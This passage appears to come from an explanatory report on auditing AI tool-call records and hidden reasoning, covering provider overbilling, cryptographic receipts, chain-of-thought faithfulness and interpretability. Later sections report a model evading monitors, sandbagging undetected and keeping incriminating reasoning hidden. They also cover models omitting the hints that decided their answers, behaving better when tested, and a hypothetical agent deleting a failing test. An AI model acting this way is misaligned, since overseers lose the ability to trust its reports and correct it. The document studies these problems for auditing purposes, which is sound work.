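Comparing an answer with its call record can't reveal errors in the record, because the record is the provider's own statement. The provider might leave out a call that ran, overstate the number of calls or tokens used, or name a better model or tool than the one used. In the ten-order example, an auditor found no search in the record and concluded that the assistant had invented its industry check. That conclusion would have been wrong if a search had run but wasn't recorded.

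### What a provider could gain by misreporting

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, use the term "commercial opaque LLM services" for services that hide their internal steps and return only the final output. Customers pay for tokens and tool calls, but the provider alone counts them. The paper gives a formula for the extra profit, P, that a provider could make by misreporting. Rearranged to separate tokens from calls, it is:

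$$P = (\hat{T}_Q T_q - T_Q \check{T}_q) + (\hat{C}_Q C_q - C_Q \check{C}_q)$$

T stands for tokens and C for calls. The subscript Q means quantity, and q means quality, which the formula treats as a cost per unit. In each bracket, the first product is what the customer pays and the second is what the work costs the provider. With invented numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $T_Q$ | Tokens used | 10 thousand |
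| $\hat{T}_Q$ | Tokens reported | 12 thousand |
| $C_Q$ | Tool calls made | 4 |
| $\hat{C}_Q$ | Tool calls reported | 6 |
| $T_q$ | Cost of a thousand tokens from the promised model | 2 cents |
| $\check{T}_q$ | Cost of a thousand tokens from the model used | 1 cent |
| $C_q$ | Cost of a call to the promised tool | 1 cent |
| $\check{C}_q$ | Cost of a call to the tool used | 0.5 cents |

For tokens, the customer pays 12 × 2 = 24 cents and the work costs 10 × 1 = 10 cents. For calls, the customer pays 6 × 1 = 6 cents and the work costs 4 × 0.5 = 2 cents. P is therefore 14 + 4 = 18 cents. For an honest provider both brackets would be zero, because the formula leaves out the normal profit margin. The inflated counts account for 6 of the 18 cents, and the cheaper model and tool account for the other 12, so a developer who corrected every count would still miss most of the overcharge.

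The paper describes providers' incentives and what they could do, and it attributes the risk to the profit motive and hidden operations, not to malice. It doesn't show that any provider has committed fraud.

A provider could replace a live web search with a cheaper search of stored pages, or write a plausible tool result without running the tool. In the second case, the record would contain the false call, which it wouldn't if the model itself had falsely claimed to use a tool. The provider could also make real but needless calls, for example by splitting a task into far too many pieces. A test of completeness wouldn't catch these, since the record would be accurate, but an auditor might notice the same query several times.

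Under the formula, the provider has no motive to leave out a call that the customer pays for. Omissions are more likely to come from ordinary software faults, such as the reported fault in OpenAI's background mode that returned a completed program without its output.

### Comparing the record with the bill

The simplest test is to compare the calls in the record with the calls on the bill. xAI makes this fairly easy because its software library gives two separate counts. According to xAI, `tool_calls` lists every call the model attempted, while `server_side_tool_usage` counts the successful ones, which determine the charge for tools priced per call.

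xAI counts both `web_search` and `browse_page` calls as web searches. If `tool_calls` contains two of each, the developer has to add them together before comparing the total of four with xAI's count.

- **If the usage count is four**, the two lists agree.
- **If it is three**, one call probably failed, for example because the page didn't exist or the arguments were malformed. xAI doesn't charge for failed calls. The usage count is only a total, so it doesn't identify which call failed.
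- **If it is five**, at least one successful call is missing from the list, and the developer has a specific discrepancy to raise with xAI.

This comparison no longer works for the cost of X searches. Since September 21, 2026, xAI has charged for each post and user profile that a search fetches, so a charge for 40 posts could come from one search or several. The Responses API reports these counts as `x_posts_fetched` and `x_users_fetched`, which a developer can compare with the bill.

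Correct token counts can easily look inflated. xAI's `prompt_tokens` adds up the input to every model pass, and each pass includes the whole conversation so far. If the inputs to three successive passes are 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, the total is 10,000, even though the final context contains only 6,000.

The main weakness of this test is that both lists come from the same company. The record and the bill will still match if a fault omits a call from both, or if the provider adds an invented call to both.

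### Planting a page or file

A developer can get independent evidence by having the assistant open a page on the developer's own web server:

1. Create a page at a long random address that no other page links to, and put a random code on it, such as "heron-4471".
2. Give the assistant the address and ask for the code.
3. Compare the server's access log with the call record and the answer.

| Access log | Call record | Likely explanation |
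|---|---|---|
| Visit at the right time | Page opened | The call ran |
| Visit at the right time | No call | The record leaves out a call |
| No visit | Page opened, and the answer has the right code | The provider used a stored copy, or the access log is incomplete |
| No visit | Page opened, but the answer has no code or a wrong one | The request failed on the way, or the call never ran |

The right code in the answer shows that the page's text reached the model, whereas a visit shows only that some program fetched the page. Each test needs a new address so that the provider can't use a copy of the page from the previous test. The number of visits is weaker evidence, since a single call can cause several visits if the provider's software retries.

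The developer can use the same page to check whether a tool reads stored copies instead of the live web, by changing the code on the page and asking about the same address again. If the answer contains the old code, the model probably received an old copy. That may be legitimate, because some tools have a setting that restricts them to stored pages.

Rare omissions take many tests to find. If the provider's software drops one call in 100 at random, 20 tests have about an 18% chance of detecting an omission, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 tests. A script can run that many, but the result applies only to calls that open pages. Searching for the page would prove little, because a new page with no links to it is unlikely to be in a search index.

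A file on the developer's server works the same way as a page. The developer has no access log for an uploaded file, because it sits on the provider's machine. Instead, the developer can upload a file of random characters and ask for its SHA-256 hash. A language model can't realistically calculate that without a program, so a correct hash shows that some program read the file, but not that it was the code in the record.

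### Running the tools on the developer's own server

A developer who needs an independent log of every call, not just test calls, can replace a hosted tool with a client-side tool or their own MCP server. If the developer's log has five requests and the provider's record has four, either the record omits a call or the provider's software sent one request twice. Comparing the requests' arguments and times usually shows which happened.

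The developer should also switch off the provider's own version of the tool. Otherwise the model may run some searches through the hosted tool instead of the developer's server, and those searches will not be in the log.

This takes considerable work, since the developer has to maintain a search service or a safe place to run code. The results may also be worse than the hosted tool's. The log also isn't evidence about hosted tools. A provider might record MCP calls perfectly and still lose some of its own searches, because different software may handle them.

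### Testing for a cheaper model

None of these tests shows which model wrote the answer. To check this, Sun and colleagues suggest sending the service questions of known difficulty and comparing its performance with what the named model should achieve.

Comparing test scores is better at detecting a provider that always substitutes another model than one that does so occasionally. Suppose the named model normally gets 90 of 100 test questions right and a cheaper one gets 70. If the provider always used the cheaper model, the drop would be obvious. If it used the cheaper model for one request in ten, the expected score would be 88, and chance can easily move a score by three points. A provider might also use the cheaper model only for simple requests, where both models give the same answer.

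A lower score doesn't prove substitution either, because the provider may have openly updated the model. Requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, rules out that explanation.

### CoIn and PALACE

Hidden reasoning tokens are harder to check than tool calls because the developer pays for them but never sees them. Sun and colleagues found that four OpenAI models available in 2025 generated 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token. An inflated count could therefore raise the bill a lot without changing the visible answer.

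Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a way for an outside auditor to check the count without reading all of the reasoning:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts the tokens and blocks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
2. It hashes the embeddings, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
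3. The auditor receives the root and asks for a random sample of the embeddings, with the hashes needed to recalculate the root. If the result differs, the sample doesn't belong to the reasoning that the provider originally submitted.
4. Two small neural networks estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. This step is meant to catch meaningless text that the provider added to raise the count.

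CoIn's widely quoted detection rate of up to 94.7% is an average for cases with three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. At that ratio, a customer who should pay for 1,000 reasoning tokens would pay for 4,000. When only 10% of the tokens were fabricated, the detection rate was 40.1%.

The network that compares blocks with answers also misjudged about 12% of honest samples, perhaps because models' reasoning often includes ideas that don't contribute to the answer. If the full audit wrongly rejects an honest count, the provider has to show the customer the original reasoning to clear itself. A provider that wants to keep its reasoning secret therefore has little incentive to join.

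*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PALACE, a method that doesn't use a hash tree. It trains small language models to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the question and answer alone. An auditor can then flag a reported count that is far from the estimate.

A version of PALACE built on the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave estimates within 33% of the true number for 88% of general questions, but for only 58 to 64% of mathematical, coding and medical ones. With a margin that wide, a provider could overstate a single count by 20% without being noticed. Errors partly cancel over many answers, and this version's error in the total was 5 to 17%, depending on the subject. PALACE is therefore more useful for checking a monthly bill than a single answer.

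Both groups tested their methods on reasoning from DeepSeek's open models, not on a commercial provider's bills. The methods count reasoning tokens, so neither can show whether a search ran or a program was left out. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider could evade both methods, because the provider supplies evidence that the methods rely on.

### Commitments and signatures

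The root in CoIn is a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. A provider could commit to its tool calls in the same way. If an answer involved eight calls, the provider would send the developer one root with the answer. In a later dispute over the third call, the provider could reveal that call and three hashes, and the developer could confirm that the call was part of the original record without seeing the other seven.

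A commitment shows only that the record hasn't changed since the provider committed to it. Sun and colleagues point out that if a provider adds fabricated calls before committing, those calls will also pass this check.

A digital signature shows who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it. The NabaOS receipts described earlier are similar, but they use one secret key both to create and to check a signature. That is enough to catch a model's false claims, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between a provider and a developer, because anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. The usual solution is for the provider to sign with a secret key and publish a matching key for checking signatures.

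A provider can still sign a false record. But the developer would then have a statement that the provider can't deny making, and could compare it with other evidence, such as the access log of a planted page.

Without the provider's help, developers can show an end user that they haven't altered their copy of a reply since it was timestamped. They can do this by sending a hash of each reply to an independent timestamping service as soon as the reply arrives. The timestamp doesn't prove that the copy matches what the provider sent.

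### Signed bills

The most complete design so far is TokenProv, which Du, Feng and colleagues published in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (November 2026). It covers services in which the customer reaches the provider through a broker, a company that passes requests on to several model providers.

In the paper's example, a customer authorises at most two calls to a particular model, one to draft a report summary and one to check it. The software that runs the agent could add a third call, the broker could use a cheaper model, or the provider could overstate the token count. The broker could also bill the draft twice and leave out the check. Each receipt would be genuine and the total would add up, so checking each receipt separately wouldn't reveal the fault.

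In TokenProv, both parties to each handoff sign a record of it. The auditor requires exactly one receipt for every call that a provider accepted. If the broker leaves out the check, the provider can send its signed record of that call directly to the auditor, who will notice the missing receipt. In tests with five models, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request to the model's own work, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts at fraud.

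The guarantee covers only calls for which the auditor receives a signed record, so the auditor cannot see a call if everyone who holds its record withholds it. TokenProv also focuses on model calls and their token charges. To show that a hosted search ran, the search service would need to sign a similar record.

### Attested hardware and mathematical proofs

An auditor who relies on a signed record still has to trust the signer. Attested hardware lets the auditor rely partly on the processor's maker instead. The provider runs its software in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to prevent tampering by the machine's operator. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the software, and the auditor compares it with the hash of an approved version. If they match, the auditor knows which program produced the record.

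For tool calls, the approved program would have to run the tools and write the log itself. If only the model ran in the protected area, ordinary software outside it could still drop a search from the record. Even a fully protected system can't ensure that a web page's contents are true.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's internal numbers. It would expose a substituted model, but not a false answer from a model that ran correctly. According to *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, one such system needs minutes per query and another is thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

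Newer designs are meant to reduce this overhead. Du and colleagues postponed the proofs until an audit, which in a test with eight calls cut the delay their protocol added for the customer from 1.2 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The provider still has to produce the proofs if someone asks for them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also uses proofs to audit services for substituted models and excessive token charges, and is designed to keep the overhead low for honest providers.

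### Trust, cost and availability

| Method | What it can establish | Whom the developer must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The token count matches the reasoning submitted, which looks relevant | The auditor, and the provider not to submit invented reasoning | The provider reveals part of its reasoning to the auditor |
| PALACE | The token count is plausible | The auditor, and the provider's sample data | The provider has to release samples of its reasoning |
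| Commitment | The record hasn't changed since the commitment | The provider, for the original record | Little computation, but the provider has to change its API |
| Signed receipt | The key holder issued this record | The key holder, and the tool's output | Under 15 milliseconds per answer in NabaOS |
| Attested hardware | An approved program produced the record | The chip maker, and whoever approved the program | Under 3% of throughput, according to Sun and colleagues, plus special hardware |
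| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced the output | The proof system, and whoever identifies the model | Minutes or more of computing in older systems |

All of these need the provider's cooperation when the tools are hosted. Call records from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't appear to include a signature or attestation that a developer could verify, although a large customer might be able to negotiate one. CoIn, PALACE and TokenProv are research systems.

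Research systems for recording what agents do rarely have such protection either. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind PALACE) call the protection of a record against later changes "trace assurance". They distinguish ordinary logs from tamper-evident records, in which changes are detectable, and from attested records. The published descriptions of the systems they compared didn't establish that any had tamper-evident or attested records. A system may have protection that its description omits, but as described, these systems would let whoever operates the agent edit, shorten or reorder the log.

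That is acceptable for debugging, where the same people write and read the log, but not when one company audits another. Stronger protection can also conflict with privacy, because deleting personal data from a record may remove what an auditor needs to check. Wang and colleagues suggest committing only to a record's structure, meaning its steps and their order. An auditor could then detect a deleted or reordered call without seeing its arguments.

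The closest thing to a commitment in a commercial API may be the encrypted content that developers already store. Sun and colleagues consider it a significant advance that Claude Opus 4 returns its full reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic's encrypted search results could serve a similar purpose, since Anthropic can't change the developer's copy after sending it. In a dispute over what a page said, the developer could ask Anthropic to decrypt that copy, but would have to trust Anthropic to do so honestly.

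## What a complete record does not explain

Even if the provider's record of the ten-order answer is complete and true, an auditor can't tell from it why the model wrote a program that treats blanks as zeros. In many cases, it is also unclear whether the tool's output affected the answer.

### Influence and support

A tool output influences an answer if the answer would have been different without it. It supports the answer if its content is a good reason to believe the answer. Wang and colleagues keep influence and support apart because either can occur without the other:

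| | The output supports the answer | The output doesn't support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **It influenced the answer** | A search returns today's share price, and the model copies it | A search returns last year's price, and the model presents it as today's |
| **It didn't influence the answer** | A program solves 3x + 11 = 14, but the model would have written x = 1 anyway | A search returns irrelevant pages, and the model ignores them |

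An auditor can judge support by comparing the output with the answer. Influence is harder to judge, because it depends on what the model would have written without the output. An output that comes just before the answer in the log may have had no effect on it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat influence as something to infer, for example by repeating the run without the output. If the model names a source for its answer, they call the link "declared" and consider it the weakest kind of evidence.

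Two papers study how tool use affects the answers of models that examine images. *ToolGate* (2026) compared the answers a model would give just before and just after a tool call. In 309 cases, the earlier answer was right but the tool's output was wrong, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This figure is rough because another model judged the tool outputs, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the calls. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examines cases in which tool calls don't help a model solve anything it couldn't solve without them. The record of such a run can include a real call and a correct output that contributed nothing to the answer.

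### The choice behind the code

An executed program is an exact account of one computation. The record contains no such account of the earlier step, in which the model generated the line `fillna(0)` through an internal calculation with billions of numbers.

Several explanations fit the same record:

- The model treated a blank as an order that brought in no money.
- The model reproduced a line that is common in its training data, and nothing in this particular file affected the choice.
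- Something else in the context, such as the column's name or an earlier message, made zero more likely.

If the first explanation is right, telling the model what a blank means should change the code. If the third is right, renaming the column might change it. The program is the same under all three explanations, so rereading it can't show which one is right.

### Reasoning summaries, encrypted reasoning and thought signatures

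Many models generate text known as the chain of thought before they call a tool or answer, and this is the obvious place to look for the reason. Some developers of open models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, return this text in full, but most large hosted assistants don't.

Many providers offer a reasoning summary instead. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) defines a summary as an abstraction that the provider controls and that doesn't reproduce the reasoning word for word. For the shop's question, it might read "Handling missing values before averaging", which doesn't explain the zero. The summary may misrepresent the chain of thought, which may itself misrepresent what produced the code, and the developer can't check for either problem.

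OpenAI's API can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer can only store and send back. *When the Chain Breaks* counts this as no access to the reasoning, since the developer's software can't use the text.

Google's version is called a thought signature. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes it as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process. In Google's example, a user asks the assistant to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure:

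1. The model calls `check_flight`, and the API attaches signature A to the call.
2. The developer's program returns "delayed" and a departure time of 12 PM, and sends signature A back unchanged.
3. The model calls `book_taxi` for 10 AM, with signature B.
4. The developer's program returns the booking result with both signatures, and the model writes its answer.

With Gemini 3 models, a request fails if it is missing a required signature. If the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Google doesn't offer the signature as a way to verify who issued a record, despite its name.

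The readable part of this record is enough to check the booking, because 10 AM is two hours before 12 PM. If the model had booked the taxi for 9 AM, the developer would want to know whether it had allowed for traffic or miscalculated. The developer would have the relevant reasoning stored in the signatures but would be unable to read it.

### How often stated reasoning omits a cause

Even the full chain of thought may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers measure its faithfulness by planting a cause they know about:

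1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in biology believes the answer is C".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and 70 of the chains of thought acknowledge it, the faithfulness rate is 70%.

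The best-known results date from 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training had taught models to exploit such hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In another study Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

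Young extended the test to 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. One kind of hint only changed the order of the options. The other five, which added text, changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

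The result also depends heavily on who or what judges the cases. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied a second method to the same 10,276 cases, searching for key phrases and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
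| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Most of the gap arises because a chain of thought can mention a hint without relying on it. For example, it might note the professor's opinion, then present C as the result of an independent calculation. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the stated argument depends on the professor's opinion may not. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other.

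DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% in *Lie to Me* does not show that its reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed too.

Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the hints' influence. In 11.8% of cases, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either text. Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. The prompt may explain part of the gap more simply, since it told the models to select exactly one answer and so gave them little reason to discuss anything else.

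These experiments show that a plausible chain of thought can omit the factor that decided the answer. An auditor who read "I'll treat blanks as zero because no payment was recorded" would therefore have a good hypothesis to test, but not an established cause. The experiments don't provide an error rate for the shop's program, because they involve multiple-choice questions and deliberately misleading hints, and a model might describe an ordinary coding choice more faithfully or less faithfully than it did in those tests.

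### GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

The provider can read the whole chain of thought, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that this has become less informative. Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its reasoning is less able to detect what it is doing. It is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

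OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they concern what Astra can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the company concludes that it needs ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

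A forum post on an Anthropic model, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects more generally that monitoring the text misses any reasoning that never appears in it. Changes in how companies build models could make such unwritten reasoning more common. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and so can do more work before they write anything. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

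### Controlled re-runs

A developer can test a possible cause by changing one thing in the request and running it again, without reading any reasoning. Suppose the shop's developer sends the original question and file 20 times, each in a new conversation, and 17 of the 20 programs fill the blanks with zero. The developer then adds a note that a blank means "unknown" and sends the request another 20 times, and 3 of the 20 programs use zero.

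If the note had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 such experiments. The developer can therefore conclude that the note changes the model's usual choice, and can add it to the product's instructions. Since 3 of 20 programs still used zero, the product also needs a check for missing values.

The experiment doesn't show why the note worked. The model may have assumed that blanks meant zero until the note corrected it, or the note may only have drawn attention to the blanks, in which case any mention of them would have helped. The developer could test this with a note that says only "this column contains blanks". If only about 3 programs still use zero, mentioning the blanks is enough, but if about 17 do, the note also has to say what the blanks mean.

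The re-runs measure how often the model makes a choice under certain conditions, but they don't establish what caused it to write the original program. Each run generates new hidden reasoning. The original run may have been typical, but the developer can't replay it. The comparison is fair only if the model version, system instructions and tool settings stay the same.

In a longer task, keeping the earlier steps fixed and changing just one can be more informative. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support assistant that receives a message with a hidden command to issue a full refund. The assistant looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out an earlier decision, though someone reading the log might blame that call. To find the step that mattered, the paper proposes changing each candidate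 step and checking whether the outcome changes. It reports that language models asked to find the responsible step by reading a log were right only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) applies a similar method to tool outputs. The experimenters kept a model's call and everything before it the same, but replaced the image the tool returned with a random section of the picture. They compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer. The paper calls the result a local estimate because it doesn't capture the call's full effect on an answer the model writes freely.

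Developers can make such swaps with client-side tools, since their own program supplies the output, but usually not with hosted tools, where the provider passes the output straight to the model.

Re-runs can also produce results that are hard to explain. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave three AI agents 43 simulated tasks, each ending in an action such as a refund. They then made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could no longer establish that the action was justified. The agents acted less often, but still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of runs.

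In a further version, the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. One might expect this to reassure the agents, but it made them more cautious:

| Model | Acted when the record was missing | Acted when the requester also vouched for it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

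The claim may have seemed suspicious or drawn attention to the missing record. Lin and colleagues point out that their tests measure the agent's behaviour, not how it interpreted the missing evidence.

### Studying the model's internals

The most direct approach is to examine the calculation inside the model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimated the sum, the other calculated that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

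The model's answer was right, but its explanation didn't describe the process the researchers had found. This needn't be deception, since the model could have learned to explain addition from textbooks while developing a different way of doing it during training. If it had run `36 + 59` in Python instead, the record would contain the exact operation that produced 95, but not the reason the model chose to use Python.

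In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied that second question, why a model calls a tool at all, in seven open models, mainly Qwen3-8B. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when the request used a verb such as "write" and replied in text when it used one such as "discuss".

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which passes lists of numbers called activations to the next. The researchers took the activations at layer 24, just before the model generated its first word or tool call, and averaged the difference over 300 pairs:

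$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{write}} - h_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

Here, $h_i$ is the list of activations for the two versions of request $i$, and "write" and "discuss" stand for the two groups of verbs. The researchers call the result, $\mu$, the tool-call vector, which is a list of numbers. Adding it to the activations for the "discuss" requests made the model begin a tool call every time, and subtracting it from those for the "write" requests stopped the calls.

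The researchers found that most of Qwen3-8B's tendency to call a tool came from the prompt's template for formatting tool calls. With neutral wording, the average probability of a call was 85%. Verbs like "discuss" reduced it to 0.4%, while verbs like "write" had little effect. When the researchers removed the template, the probability fell to almost zero even with neutral wording. An auditor would not guess this from the transcript and could naturally assume that "write" causes the call.

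The vector had a weaker effect in long, realistic conversations. In simulated customer-service tasks with up to 43 tools, subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns that would otherwise have been text. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the tool-call vector clearly matters.

The study also covers only whether a model calls a tool, not which tool it picks, what arguments it writes or whether the call is appropriate, so it couldn't explain `fillna(0)`.

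This kind of work requires access to a model's activations. Anyone with suitable hardware can get them from an open model, but only the provider and people it authorises can get them from Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 Astra. A developer could study an open model instead, but the results might not apply to the hosted one. The strength of the effect varied even among the seven open models. When the researchers tried the coding vector on web searches, database queries and emails, it switched the decision in every case for Qwen3-8B but in only 43% of cases for Granite-3.3-8B.

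Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better explanation either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by using them to predict whether an edit to the input will change a model's behaviour. In a preliminary analysis of one tool that examines internals, the output largely restated patterns already visible in the transcript. The tools in the study also tended to push predictions towards "no effect", whether or not the edit had one.

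### When the first three questions are enough

A developer might reply that an audit rarely needs to answer the fourth question, why the model made its choice, because knowing what ran, what it returned and whether the answer follows is often enough to decide what to do next. This is true for the shop, where the developer can correct the average without knowing why the model chose zero.

Lin and colleagues' work suggests that the reply also holds for many higher-stakes actions. They built 656 test cases and, for all but the simplest group, a program that checks whether an agent had the necessary evidence before it acted. The program uses the tool calls and their results, not hidden reasoning. For example, before refunding charge C2, an agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate. Looking up charge C1 isn't enough, even if both are for $49.99.

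In tasks that called for a single action, agents made 37 to 67% of their attempts to act before they had the evidence, depending on the model and the software around it. The refund might still be correct, so checking only the outcome would miss this. The method requires someone to specify in advance what evidence each action needs, which is easier for refunds than for open-ended research.

A complete record is less useful when an auditor has to judge why the model chose a particular rule. Suppose an employer's assistant writes a program that ranks job applicants and deducts points for gaps in employment. The code contains the exact rule, and every score follows from it. But the employer also needs to know whether the applicants' names or sex affected the choice of rule. An auditor can test for this by re-running the task with changed names, without access to the model's internals. The re-runs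 could show that the model chooses the rule more often for one group, but not whether an applicant's group affected the choice in a particular case.

Intent is even harder to establish from the record. If a coding agent deletes a login test that it was told to repair, it may have misunderstood the task or found a shortcut to make the remaining tests pass. The commands are the same either way, but a developer would be much less willing to trust the agent with the next task if it had taken a shortcut. An admission in the chain of thought would be strong evidence of a shortcut, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that the agent misunderstood, especially for a model that, like Astra, is less likely to include incriminating information.

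Re-runs may not settle the question either, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does in normal use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated this problem for that model. Evidence from the model's internals would then be the most useful, but developers can't obtain it for a hosted model, and Gong and colleagues' method wouldn't distinguish a shortcut from a mistake.
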